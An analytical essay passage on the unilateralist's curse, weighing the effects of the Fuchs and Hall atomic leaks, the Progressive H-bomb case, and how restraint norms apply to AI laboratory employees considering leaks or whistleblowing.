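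| Norwood's biographer | Five years | Her help with problems that had blocked Soviet reactors |

The two American officials' estimates date from a time when the West knew very little about the Soviet programme. Hansard (1951) records Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, telling Parliament that the West could only imagine what the Soviets knew, "because we cannot know". The staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reasoned that the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945. This comparison shows what the secrets were worth to the Americans, whose shortages differed from those of the Soviets.

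Forecasts by people who didn't know how much the spies had passed on are also evidence of how much time the spying saved, but they conflict. *Book Review Roundtable*, in which Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues discuss a history of American atomic intelligence, gives examples. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets could not build a bomb before mid-1951, which fits a saving of about two years. But several scientists and diplomats had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets could test one by 1949. If they had judged Soviet physics correctly, the spies saved very little time.

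Soviet participants gave most of the credit to the physicists. In *The Khariton version*, Yuli Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that the intelligence service was responsible for the first Soviet bomb. Khariton had a stake in the matter because he ran the Soviet weapons laboratory. But a senior official of the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service, who had more to gain by saying the opposite, also insisted in The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* that the physicists did most of the work.

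Khariton also told The Independent that his team had been working on its own design and switched to the American one because the American one had already worked. Holloway thinks the intelligence on plutonium was very important too. Some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously, so a gun-type plutonium bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, would go off too early and fizzle. A plutonium bomb therefore needs implosion. The Soviets had no plutonium to test and did not know this until the spies told them.

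Dean's estimate covers Fuchs alone and the biographer's covers Norwood, while the other two cover several spies together. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) quotes an informant's report that Oscar Seborer also handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". Because the spies' information overlapped, losing either Fuchs or Hall alone would have delayed the Soviets less than losing all of the spies, and losing Hall alone might have barely delayed them.

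### Waiting for uranium

Even a complete bomb design saves no time without fissile material. In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide. The first Soviet experimental reactor would need 46 tons of uranium, and the first reactor for producing plutonium would need 150. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) describes how physicists in secret police uniforms searched occupied Germany for more. Khariton and a colleague learned that a large stock was in a town called Neustadt, but about twenty towns had that name. They visited ten before they found over 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels at a leather tannery.

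The Soviets took about 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany in all. According to Khariton, Kurchatov thought this saved a year, as much as Dean's lower estimate of the time saved by Fuchs's information. The uranium shortage continued to affect the programme, which by 1951 employed over 600,000 people, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947. But the plutonium reactor did not start until June 1948, and engineers then had to shut it down to fix technical problems. Los Alamos had taken 28 months from its opening in March 1943 to the first implosion test. If the Soviet weapons laboratory, which opened in spring 1946, had worked as fast without help, it would have had a design in the second half of 1948. That was probably before there was enough plutonium for a bomb, in which case the stolen design would have saved no time.

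This comparison probably overestimates what the Soviet laboratory could have done without the leaks. It would have learned about spontaneous fission only after a Soviet reactor had made some plutonium, and might have wasted a year or more on a gun-type design. Some of the spies could also provide information about reactors, which helped with the real bottleneck. One to two years is still a reasonable estimate of the time the leaks saved, but six months would not be surprising.

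Some of the intelligence may even have slowed the Soviet bomb project. Before the war, Soviet scientists favoured centrifuges for separating uranium. In 1942, after Kurchatov reviewed the intelligence, they turned to gaseous diffusion, which they trusted because the Americans were using it. Their first diffusion plant, with 6,200 machines, could enrich uranium to only 75 per cent, not the 90 per cent they wanted, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Centrifuges later proved about fifty times as efficient as diffusion. Ord thinks engineers could have got them working during the war, although the American and Soviet teams had both had trouble with them.

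### The case that the leaks kept the peace

Defenders of the leaks make an argument about deterrence:

1. Without the leaks, the American monopoly would have lasted longer.
2. In the extra years, the United States would have been more likely to use the bomb against the Soviet Union or its allies, or to force concessions by threatening to.
3. The early Soviet bomb prevented this.

The first premise is probably true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Even with the leaks, the Americans had a monopoly until August 1949, and they did not know how far the Soviets had got, so Soviet progress could not have deterred them before then. If Hall and Fuchs prevented an American attack by helping the Soviets build the bomb, the attack would have come between late 1949 and about 1952.

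The best evidence of how American leaders would have used a longer atomic monopoly is how they used the one they had. Some, including Byrnes, hoped to gain from it, and there was talk of a "master card" in the negotiations over Eastern Europe. But Holloway found that they never worked out a clear strategy for winning concessions with it. The United States was demobilising and had only nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948. When Stalin blockaded Berlin in 1948, the Americans did not use the bomb. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that the West was "not inclined to exploit its window of opportunity".

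Fuchs also told the Soviets how few bombs the Americans had. This may have done more to prevent American coercion in those years than his help with the Soviet bomb, because American threats were less frightening if the Soviets knew how small the arsenal was. The same information also made it safer for Stalin to take a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe, so it supports the spies' critics as much as their defenders.

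A defender could reply that 1950 was more dangerous than 1946. The American arsenal was growing, and war had broken out in Korea. In October 1949 a study for Truman reported the Atomic Energy Commission's view that atomic bombs might be an economical substitute for conventional ones even against relatively small targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted more atomic bombs as a deterrent and "as preparation for war should it prove unavoidable". So officials were ready to use atomic weapons if war came, but this isn't evidence that they planned to start one.

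American forces fought in Korea for three years without using atomic bombs. Fear of Soviet retaliation may have contributed, but the Soviet Union had hardly any bombs at first, and American leaders had other reasons to hold back, including their allies' alarm. The second premise is therefore possible but unproven. The third is even harder to establish, because nobody can identify an attack that the Soviet bomb stopped.

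An American monopoly would have been much more dangerous later in the 1950s. Holloway cites a study by the Russian weapons laboratory, which found that the roughly 1,000 fission bombs the Americans had in 1953 would not have won them a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957 they had perhaps 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. On nearly all the estimates, the Soviets would have had their own atomic bomb well before 1957 without spies.

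Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, never renounced that work. He thought the world was safer with more than one nuclear power. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued more generally that the spread of nuclear weapons could make the world safer, in a 1981 paper subtitled "More May Be Better". They may be right about the Cold War as a whole, but the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without the leaks, so the spies added a year or two of deterrence at most.

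### The case that the leaks did harm

Critics blame the leaks for making Stalin bolder, contributing to the Korean War, speeding up the arms race and damaging the prospects for international control. Each charge depends on the Soviet Union getting the bomb earlier, or on what happened when the West discovered the spying.

Stalin was already bold without a bomb. In 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves, and the Berlin blockade began fourteen months before the first Soviet test. Holloway sees this toughness as a deliberate policy to show that the Soviet Union would not be intimidated, and Stalin needed to show this most when he had no bomb. The test did not make him feel secure either. He kept it secret, and when the Americans announced it, Soviet officials made misleading claims about it.

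The most serious charge is that the leaks contributed to the Korean War, which killed more than two million people. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test, and Stalin had approved the plan earlier that year. The bomb may have given him the confidence to approve it, but so may the communist victory in China's civil war and the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea.

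Holloway says that in the late 1940s Stalin did not want a war soon but expected one in twenty or thirty years. That suggests he approved the invasion of South Korea because he thought the Americans would stay out, and having the bomb may have encouraged him to think so. He might well have made the same mistake without it. He also had so few bombs that they gave him little protection if he was wrong.

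The leaks probably sped up the arms race, though by less than the dates suggest. Truman had asked for the study on expanding atomic production in July 1949, the month before the Soviet test. The study described the expansion as a continuation of existing plans that the test had made more urgent. Timothy McDonnell, one of the reviewers in Jackson and colleagues, says the Soviet test was not even among the reasons for Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb. That is hard to believe, because the test prompted Teller's campaign and the request for advice that led to the decision.

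Teller, quoted in an older article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), believed that Fuchs also had an important influence on Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Truman had apparently not heard about Fuchs when he gave the first order. But the article mentions a second directive, six weeks later, for an all-out programme, and Teller may be right about that one because Fuchs's arrest was public by then. In the same article, Bethe calls it nonsense that Fuchs gave the Soviets useful hydrogen bomb secrets. The design Fuchs passed on in 1948 was Teller's early one, which Fermi and Ulam later found would probably not work.

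The Soviets were reacting to the Americans too. Their physicists recommended work on a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949. According to Holloway, Beria did nothing until Truman's announcement, and Stalin then signed the decrees within weeks. In other accounts, Kurchatov made the bomb a priority sooner. By 1960 the United States had over 20,000 nuclear weapons, and Holloway thinks the Soviet Union had about a tenth as many. The Americans were building far more than they needed to match the Soviets, so a later Soviet test would probably have delayed the arms race without making it much smaller.

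Negotiations over international control broke down in 1946, before the Soviets had a bomb, so getting one earlier cannot explain why the negotiations failed. The exposure of the spies might have hurt the talks, since Allan Nunn May's arrest made headlines early that year, while American officials were drafting their proposals. A committee under Acheson and Lilienthal suggested an international body that would carry out all the dangerous work, such as enriching uranium, so that countries would need fewer inspections. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, added conditions that the Soviets were sure to reject.

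In her review, Nancy Gallagher argues that Baruch saw no reason to give up the bomb because he expected the United States to keep its monopoly until it had found a defence against atomic weapons. If he had known how much Fuchs had told the Soviets, he would have had more reason to compromise. But Stalin would still have wanted a bomb. Holloway started his research sympathetic to Bohr's hopes for cooperation and finished it doubtful, although he still thinks Truman should have told Stalin about the bomb before using it. International control would probably have failed even if nobody had spied.

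### Small changes in large risks

The most important benefits and harms are small changes in the chance of a very large war. Suppose, for illustration, that the Korean War killed 2.5 million people and that the leaks made it 10 percentage points more likely. The leaks then caused 250,000 deaths in expectation. Suppose also that an American atomic attack in the early 1950s would have killed ten million people. Leaving other effects aside, the leaks saved lives on balance only if they reduced the chance of such an attack by more than 2.5 percentage points.

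Historians can't tell whether the leaks reduced the risk of an American attack by 1 percentage point or by 5. The figure for Korea is just as uncertain and could be zero. The records of what the Americans planned and did make an attack look unlikely, which weakens the case for the leaks, but they can't show that the risk was too small to matter. It is still unknown whether Fuchs and Hall did more good than harm.

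### What Fuchs and Hall could have known

Fuchs and Hall knew none of this when they decided, so judging their decision rather than its results means asking what they could have found out about Stalin and how much they could reasonably have expected to gain.

Much of Stalin's record was public by 1941. Newspapers had covered the Moscow show trials, his pact with Hitler and his attack on Finland. Physicists also had an example from their own field. The Soviet Union had refused to let Kapitza return to Cambridge, officially because it didn't have enough scientists, and the refusal had caused an outcry in the West. The full scale of the killing and the camps was much less clear. The Soviet Union was also fighting Germany, with enormous losses, and many sensible people in the West thought well of it, though that is very different from trusting Stalin with an atomic bomb. Greenglass, the Los Alamos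 machinist, believed that Soviet leaders used force only "with pain in their hearts", which the evidence did not support.

Whatever Stalin's character, Fuchs also risked giving the Germans information about the bomb. He started passing information to the Soviets around August 1941, and by October the Germans were close to Moscow. British physicists had worked out that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of enriched uranium, which the German programme seems never to have understood. The Germans might have learned this if they had captured Fuchs's reports. That did not happen, but he could not have ruled it out.

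Hall faced no such danger in the autumn of 1944, when the German army was in retreat, and his aim of preventing an American monopoly on the bomb was more reasonable than Fuchs's faith in Soviet policy. But he knew almost nothing about how the United States would behave with a monopoly, because no country had ever had one. He also had to guess how long it would last. Groves and his allies expected it to last long enough for the United States to find a defence, in which case a leak would matter more. Bohr expected it to be short. If Bohr was right, Hall was taking a serious risk to end the monopoly a year or two sooner.

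Given what they could have known, both men were unwise to risk so much on political guesses that they had not tested on anyone who disagreed. Hall, at least, could have waited, because he would still have remembered how the bomb worked, and he could never take back what he told the Soviets in 1944. His worry about blackmail at the peace conference was urgent, but technical information could not have given the Soviets a bomb by then. He could have kept quiet until he saw whether fascists were coming to power in Washington, where Roosevelt won another four-year term in November 1944.

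## Which rules would have stopped which acts

Hall could have allowed for the chance that he was wrong by waiting to see how American politics developed. The rules for unilateralist situations allow for the same chance in anyone deciding whether to act alone. Whether the rules are worth following depends partly on which acts they prevent, and they can be tested on seven acts from the history of the bomb.

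The verdicts below are this report's reconstruction. Bostrom and colleagues don't apply their rules to any of these acts, and the historians who describe the acts don't discuss the rules. "Stopped" means that a person who sincerely followed the rule, knowing what he knew at the time, would not have acted. "Depends" means that the answer changes with who votes or, for the arbitrary decider, with who happens to decide. Szilard, Einstein, Bohr and Teller were asking others to act, which the principle of conformity allows. The table applies a stricter test to them by treating the request as an act.

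| Act | Deliberation | Discount | Institution | Vote | Imagined vote | Arbitrary decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joliot-Curie publishes the neutron estimate, 1939 | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Szilard campaigns for secrecy, 1939–40 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, 1939 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
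| Bohr urges Roosevelt and Churchill to inform the Soviet Union, 1944 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, except for talking to Frankfurter | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Fuchs leaks to the Soviet Union, 1940s | Stopped | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped | Depends | Stopped |
| Hall leaks to the Soviet Union, from 1944 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Depends | Stopped |
| Teller presses for the hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends | Depends | Depends |

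None of the rules would have stopped Einstein's letter. The few physicists who were worried enough to approach the government agreed with one another, Fermi had already briefed the Navy, and the letter left the decision to the President.

The deliberation rule would not have stopped Joliot-Curie, because it requires only discussion, not agreement, and he spent a week exchanging telegrams with Szilard's group before he sent off his paper. It would have stopped Fuchs and Hall, who could not have discussed their plans with their colleagues without giving themselves away. An arbitrary decider would almost certainly have stopped them too. If five of the 300 or so people with useful access were willing to leak, the chance of picking one of those five at random is less than 2 per cent.

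### Doubtful people and certain people

The discount rule requires a bigger margin as the number of possible actors grows. The formula gives a threshold of 1 for four people and about 2.9 for 300. A physicist at Los Alamos should therefore have leaked only if the benefit he expected was nearly three times the size of a typical error.

Hall probably couldn't have met that standard. He thought American fascism unlikely, and his view that a serious mistake was better than timidity suggests he knew he might be making one. But he later recalled having been far too sure of himself when he was young, and if he felt no real doubt in 1944, the rule would have allowed him to act.

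The rule would not have stopped Fuchs, because its threshold is a multiple of a person's typical error. Someone who believes he is hardly ever wrong will think that error is tiny and set his threshold close to zero. Fuchs had complete confidence in Soviet policy when he passed on the implosion design. The rule would have stopped him only after the war, when he began to have doubts, and by then the Soviets had the design. It would not have stopped Teller either, for a similar reason. He had been working on the hydrogen bomb since 1942, and the opposition of eight eminent advisers did not change his mind.

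Joliot-Curie's case is closer to borderline. He supported secrecy in principle and objected only that it wouldn't work. If the news was going to come out anyway, publishing did little harm or good, and so small a benefit would not clear even the threshold of 0.54 for two laboratories. Publishing first was worth much more to his own team, but credit for the team doesn't count towards the common good.

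### Nothing to obey in 1939

In April 1939 no law covered fission research, and the custom among physicists was to publish. Deferring to that custom could not have lifted the curse, so a rule of deferring to institutions gave Joliot-Curie no reason to delay publication and Szilard no reason to stop urging secrecy.

Secrecy laws already covered Fuchs's and Hall's work when they were spying, so the institution rule would have stopped them whatever they believed about Stalin. It would have allowed Teller's appeals to officials, who had a right to hear them. Bohr's case is mixed because a British minister and the British ambassador knew what he was trying to do, but Frankfurter had no formal clearance. A strict reading of the rule would have forbidden the conversation with him that got Bohr to the President.

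Deference also means accepting an institution's mistakes and changes of mind. Anyone at Columbia who deferred to Pegram, the head of the department, published in 1939 and withheld the graphite figure in 1940.

### Who would have voted

In the spring of 1939, eight physicists had neutron results worth hiding, three in Paris and the five who wrote the two Columbia papers. If Rabi was right that only Szilard wanted to withhold the Columbia results, and if the three in Paris agreed with one another, these eight would have voted seven to one for publishing. But Szilard would have won a vote among the six groups that he and his friends approached, since five of them agreed to secrecy.

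A vote of the advisers in October 1949 would have stopped Teller by eight to zero. If Seaborg, Teller, Lawrence and Alvarez had also voted, all on Teller's side, the count would have been eight to four. Adding the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission would have made it eleven to six. Teller's side would have drawn about level only if Acheson, Johnson and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had votes too. They knew much less physics but more about what the Soviet Union might do.

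These counts give too much weight to agreement because they treat each person as a separate source of evidence. The eight advisers reached their view in the same meeting, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than eight independent opinions would be. One comment under *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* argues that if most of the population takes its opinion from a guru, the majority view is really one man's view, and a varied minority that disagrees with him may have better evidence.

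Bohr would have lost a vote between Churchill and Roosevelt, because Churchill opposed him and Roosevelt's support alone would not have made a majority. He might have won a vote among the officials and scientists who understood his plan, since several were sympathetic and Bush and Conant were already thinking about international control.

The imagined vote on Hall's leak is the hardest to settle. In its basic form, the rule counts those who could have leaked, and they would surely have voted no. Many scientists at Los Alamos disliked the idea of a permanent American monopoly, and a proposal to tell an ally that the bomb existed might have won considerable support among them. A proposal that a junior physicist secretly hand over the design would probably have won less. The result therefore depends on what is proposed as well as who votes, and somebody in Hall's position would be tempted to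 imagine a vote on the first proposal.

The American public would probably have refused too, although Hall later wrote that he wasn't acting against its intentions. Nobody could have asked the public in 1944, but in 1946, after news of Soviet spying in Canada, Congress tightened the controls on atomic information, which suggests that there was little support for sharing it by then.

If people in all nations could vote, the result would be much less clear. Only about one person in sixteen was American, and most of the others had no obvious reason to want a single country to have the bomb. But voters in Poland or Finland had good reasons not to want Stalin to have it. The result of an imagined vote on Fuchs's leaks is uncertain in the same way.

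### Useful acts the same rules would have blocked

The discount and deliberation rules would have blocked none of the four requests. Voting would have done more harm. A vote of the Columbia group would have ended Szilard's first attempt at secrecy before it started. A vote of American physicists in late 1939 might well have rejected the censorship scheme that Breit set up the following summer, since even Lawrence said he would have opposed it six months earlier.

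Strict deference to officials would have done more harm in 1941. Oliphant would have had to leave the British report with Briggs, the responsible official, who had filed it away.

Stopping Fuchs and Hall might also have made things worse, since we don't know whether their leaks did more good than harm. The rules that would have stopped them still seem right, given what the two men could have known.

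### The objection from history

The rules seem to do fairly little harm in these seven cases, but they might have done far more in the rest of history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that when they "backtest" their principle, it is "not at all clear" that universal adoption would have done good overall. In their working paper, they write that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they call "embarrassing for our argumentation". The journal version leaves this example out.

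David Hornbein builds his case on that admission in *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*. Besides Petrov, he cites Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who got doctors in his clinic to wash their hands. He argues that much already discourages people from acting alone, including the instinct to conform, loyalty to friends, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things. He says a general principle of conformity would add to these and slow progress nearly everywhere. He would rather opponents of an act argue about the specific harm it would do.

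Several of his examples don't fit the model. Judging warnings was Petrov's job. One clinic could try washing hands and stop if it didn't help, without committing any other clinic. Schindler and Tubman weren't disagreeing with well-meaning people about what would serve the common good.

Schindler and Tubman are strong counterexamples to the institution rule, though. The laws of their time prohibited what they did, and obeying those laws would have been wrong. The condition that deference must lift the curse does little to exclude such laws, because a wicked law can prevent lone action as well as a good one can. A safer rule would also require that the institution be trying to serve the people it affects.

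Hornbein accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for caution, but he thinks people already understand the danger and that altruists acting alone are "at most a minor factor". The atomic spies are evidence against this. Hall, Nunn May and Greenglass all said they acted for peace or the safety of mankind, and the spies together probably sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people remember lone acts mainly when they succeed. This weakens the evidence from famous dissenters but doesn't reverse it. They suggest that the successes may have been rarer than the failures but more extreme. Suppose nine lone acts in ten each do 1 unit of harm and the tenth does 20 units of good. Anyone who remembers only the tenth will overestimate how often people are right to act alone, yet the ten acts together still do a net 11 units of good. The entrepreneurs Armstrong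 describes are in roughly this position. With nuclear secrets, the rare extreme outcome is more likely to be a disaster.

The seven acts are also in the table because people remember them. Ord admits that his own list of influential people favours those who turned out to have large effects. Nobody has a list of the people who considered leaking and decided against it. The seven acts aren't independent either, because Teller was involved in three of them. Only Joliot-Curie, Fuchs and Hall could act without someone else's decision. Even if those three were a random sample and had all done harm, the true share of harmful lone acts could be as low as 37 per cent, because at that rate three out of three would be harmful 5 per cent of the time. We can use the cases to see what a rule requires of a person, but not to estimate how often the rule would be right.

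The working paper also considers whether past innovators were lucky. Good luck doesn't normally last for centuries, but they may all have been making versions of one bet, that more science would be good for humanity. If that bet turned out well, they would all look wise. This protects the principle, but only by making history nearly useless as evidence for either side, because the outcome of one bet shows very little about whether it was wise.

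The remaining reply is that older pressures to conform may have been so strong that the curse partly corrected them. Suppose five people are already so timid that each acts only when they estimate an idea's value to be above the threshold that is best for a group of five. They carry out 95 per cent of the ideas worth +1 and 8 per cent of those worth −1. If they then read about the curse and double their threshold, they will carry out almost none of the bad ideas but fewer than half of the good ones. The working paper compares this to wearing a new boot on the left foot and an old moccasin on the right.

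So it matters whether the old pressures against acting alone still exist, and they vary between fields. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that modern science has little bias against acting alone, because scientists win prizes by being original and first. Joliot-Curie's team had this incentive in 1939, when it feared losing credit and funding to rivals. A physicist in weapons work who considered spying faced prison and would betray his colleagues if he went ahead, though even the threat of prison didn't stop everyone. The case for extra restraint is therefore stronger for publication than for most kinds of dissent.

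### Ellsberg and the choice of electorate

Daniel Ellsberg would have failed most of the tests in the table. The law forbade the leak. He couldn't have consulted all the other officials with access to the Pentagon Papers without alerting someone who would stop him, and he would presumably have lost a vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the principle might still permit what he did if outsiders count.

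But widening the electorate may also excuse Hall. Anyone free to choose the electorate can usually find one that agrees with him, and he will be most tempted to look for it when his colleagues disagree. A wider electorate therefore makes the principle less restrictive for whistleblowers but also easier to evade.

A reasonable safeguard is to settle who has the best claim to decide the question before imagining how they would vote. For the Vietnam War that was arguably the American voters, but secrecy had kept them from seeing how their government made its decisions. The officials with access were a poor substitute because, as another commenter on Hornbein's post points out, most of those who kept quiet had been involved in what the papers revealed. For a weapon that threatened every country, no existing body had a comparable claim to decide, which was part of Bohr's reason for wanting an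 international one.

Ellsberg's leak also faced more checks than Hall's. Newspaper editors could decline to print the papers or leave parts out, and the government could ask the courts to block publication. It did, and in 1971 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the newspapers could publish. Hall gave his information to a foreign intelligence service, where no editor or judge could stop it. Ellsberg didn't think his example extended to weapons. In 1979 he told a journalist who was writing about the hydrogen bomb that nuclear designs should stay secret.

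### A court order against one magazine

The journalist was Howard Morland, a freelance writer whose only scientific training was five undergraduate courses. With the government's permission, he spent six months visiting weapons plants and interviewing employees, and he figured out how the hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly that sold about 40,000 copies, planned to print his account in 1979 to show that nuclear secrecy protected nobody. In February it sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government went to court.

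In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that March. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He distinguished it from the Pentagon Papers, which contained historical information three to twenty years old and could do little more than embarrass the government.

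Warren's main argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, someone could correct the mistake later, but if he wrongly let it publish, he might help cause a nuclear war. Like the discount rule, this argument demands a stronger case for an irreversible step. It is open to abuse, because a government can describe almost any military secret as a step towards catastrophe.

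Experts had given sworn statements on both sides, and Warren concluded that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions". The curse arises from this kind of disagreement. At the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists, he offered to have five mediators with security clearance try to settle which passages to delete: two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The parties didn't take up the offer, and he issued the injunction.

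*The Progressive* obeyed the order, but it did not bind anyone else who could work out the same design. The magazine's editor said in a June 1979 Minnesota Public Radio recording (MPR, 1979) that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had spent a week in public libraries and published an article on thermonuclear weapons, with no contact with the magazine. A researcher for a civil liberties group found a detailed weapons report on the shelves of the Los Alamos library, where the government had put it by mistake. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a long letter to a senator setting out what he had deduced. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September.

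The government then dropped its case. *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, a reference entry from Middle Tennessee State University, attributes this to a series of events that included other newspapers publishing the information. Morland's article came out in November.

The injunction delayed one article by about six months. If twenty people or newspapers can publish a secret, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one publishes is 88 per cent. A court order that completely silences one of them reduces that chance to 86 per cent.

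The case also made the secret easier to guess. A group of government-funded scientists complained that officials had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct when they argued for the injunction. That confirmation would have greatly helped a reader who was trying to choose among several possible designs.

### What limits on access do that a norm cannot

A norm of restraint works only on people who accept it. Suppose twenty people can each carry out an act worth −1. If nobody adopts the discount rule, somebody acts 97 per cent of the time. If fifteen adopt it and five ignore it, somebody still acts about 59 per cent of the time, and that person is nearly always one of the five.

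The people who ignore a norm are also unlikely to be a random sample, because someone who is certain sees less need to adopt it than someone with doubts. A norm at Los Alamos might have stopped Hall, but it probably wouldn't have stopped Fuchs, who was already breaking a law that carried a long prison sentence. It might even make the average lone act worse, because careful people would stop acting alone and reckless people would continue.

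Limits on access don't depend on anyone's consent. They reduce the number of people who can act, and they can exclude those who seem most likely to. The Manhattan Project reduced the number a good deal, since most of its workers didn't know they were building a bomb, but it screened people badly, as Fuchs's clearance showed.

A project can also divide a secret so that no one person can leak all of it. If 300 people each have a one in a thousand chance of leaking, giving half of them one part of a design and the other half the rest cuts the chance that the whole design leaks from 26 per cent to about 2 per cent. Dividing the secret helps much less when a foreign service is recruiting leakers and they are no longer rare. If one person in sixty leaks, as may have happened during the war, it reduces the chance only from over 99 per cent to 85 per cent.

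Access is hard to control for long. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the British and American programmes between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. Groves expected more to leak when the scientists went home after the war, so he commissioned the Smyth report to publish much of what they knew. The report made clear what they could disclose, and anyone who revealed more could be prosecuted.

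Even that went slightly wrong. The first edition included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials cut the sentence from the next edition. The Soviets compared the two editions line by line and learned from the omission that the problem was important.

Another drawback of tight limits on access is that people who know nothing about a project can't argue against it. Only a handful of informed opponents could make their case to Truman before he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. Tight limits also stop good leaks as well as bad ones, and a stricter system might have kept the Vietnam study from Ellsberg. And they can't exclude people who need a secret to do their work. Los Alamos brought Fuchs in as a theoretical physicist, and he could hardly have helped design the implosion bomb without knowing how it worked.

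## What the argument asks of employees at AI laboratories

Companies that build advanced AI have to trust employees with secrets, as Los Alamos had to trust Fuchs. The people who train and test a model have to know how it works, so thousands of employees at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other laboratories know things that outsiders don't. Some of them think the industry is taking dangerous risks. Their possible responses range from complaining to a manager to posting a secret on the internet, and the unilateralist's curse matters much more for some than for others.

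| Act | Can one person do it alone? | Can anyone undo it? | How many others could do it? | How much the curse matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting internally | Yes, but managers decide what happens next | Yes | Everyone who knows about the problem | Hardly at all |
| Signing a joint letter | No. It needs other signatories and a reader willing to act | The signature, yes. The publicity, no | Most of the staff at several companies | Very little |
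| Resigning publicly | Yes | The job, perhaps. The statement, no | Any employee | Little, unless the statement gives away secrets |
| Reporting to a regulator | Yes, but officials decide what to do about it | Mostly. Officials can drop a case and keep the information confidential | Everyone who knows about the problem | Little, if officials check the report |
| Telling the press | Nearly. A journalist has to agree | No | Everyone who knows about the problem | A good deal |
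| Releasing technical secrets | Yes | No | Everyone with access | Fully |

A mistaken objection at work wastes a meeting. A company should want to hear some mistaken objections, because otherwise people with good ones would also keep quiet. Employees would be misusing the discount rule if they applied it to their own complaints.

Technical secrets include a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and methods for getting round its safeguards. Suppose 2,000 people have access to such a secret, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly judging that releasing it would do good. If they judge independently and act on their judgement, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 per cent. To keep that chance below 10 per cent, the company would have to hire people who each had less than a 1 in 19,000 chance of making the mistake, or limit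 access to about 100 people.

Two thousand people could plausibly know a training method that many teams use, but that number is probably too high for the weights of an unreleased model. The example also assumes that everyone who favours a release would act, when many would be too afraid. Even so, a company can't rely on good judgement alone to protect a secret that thousands of people know.

An employee who goes to the press might tell a reporter that the company skipped a safety test, which the reporter can check by asking other employees. He might instead hand over instructions for disabling a model's safeguards, which amounts to releasing a technical secret through somebody who may not understand it. The need for a journalist's consent is also a weaker check than it looks, because an employee can keep trying newspapers until one agrees.

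### One resignation and 1,300 signatures

A public resignation affects other people mainly through what the person says when leaving. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic. He said one reason was that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), this increased alarm about AI while senators were debating a bill that would make developers show they were taking reasonable precautions. Coxon left the decision on the bill to the senators, so he was persuading others rather than acting alone.

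The senators still had reason to interpret what Coxon said carefully. If thousands of people hold independent views about how dangerous their work is, the one who resigns in public will probably be among the most worried. If 5,000 estimates have independent, standard normal errors, the highest is too high by about 3.7 standard deviations on average. But Coxon's claim was about what his colleagues believe, which is easier to check than his own estimate of the danger.

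Employees of several competing AI companies had already published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement supports Coxon's claim that people in the industry are worried, but it doesn't mention anyone dying.

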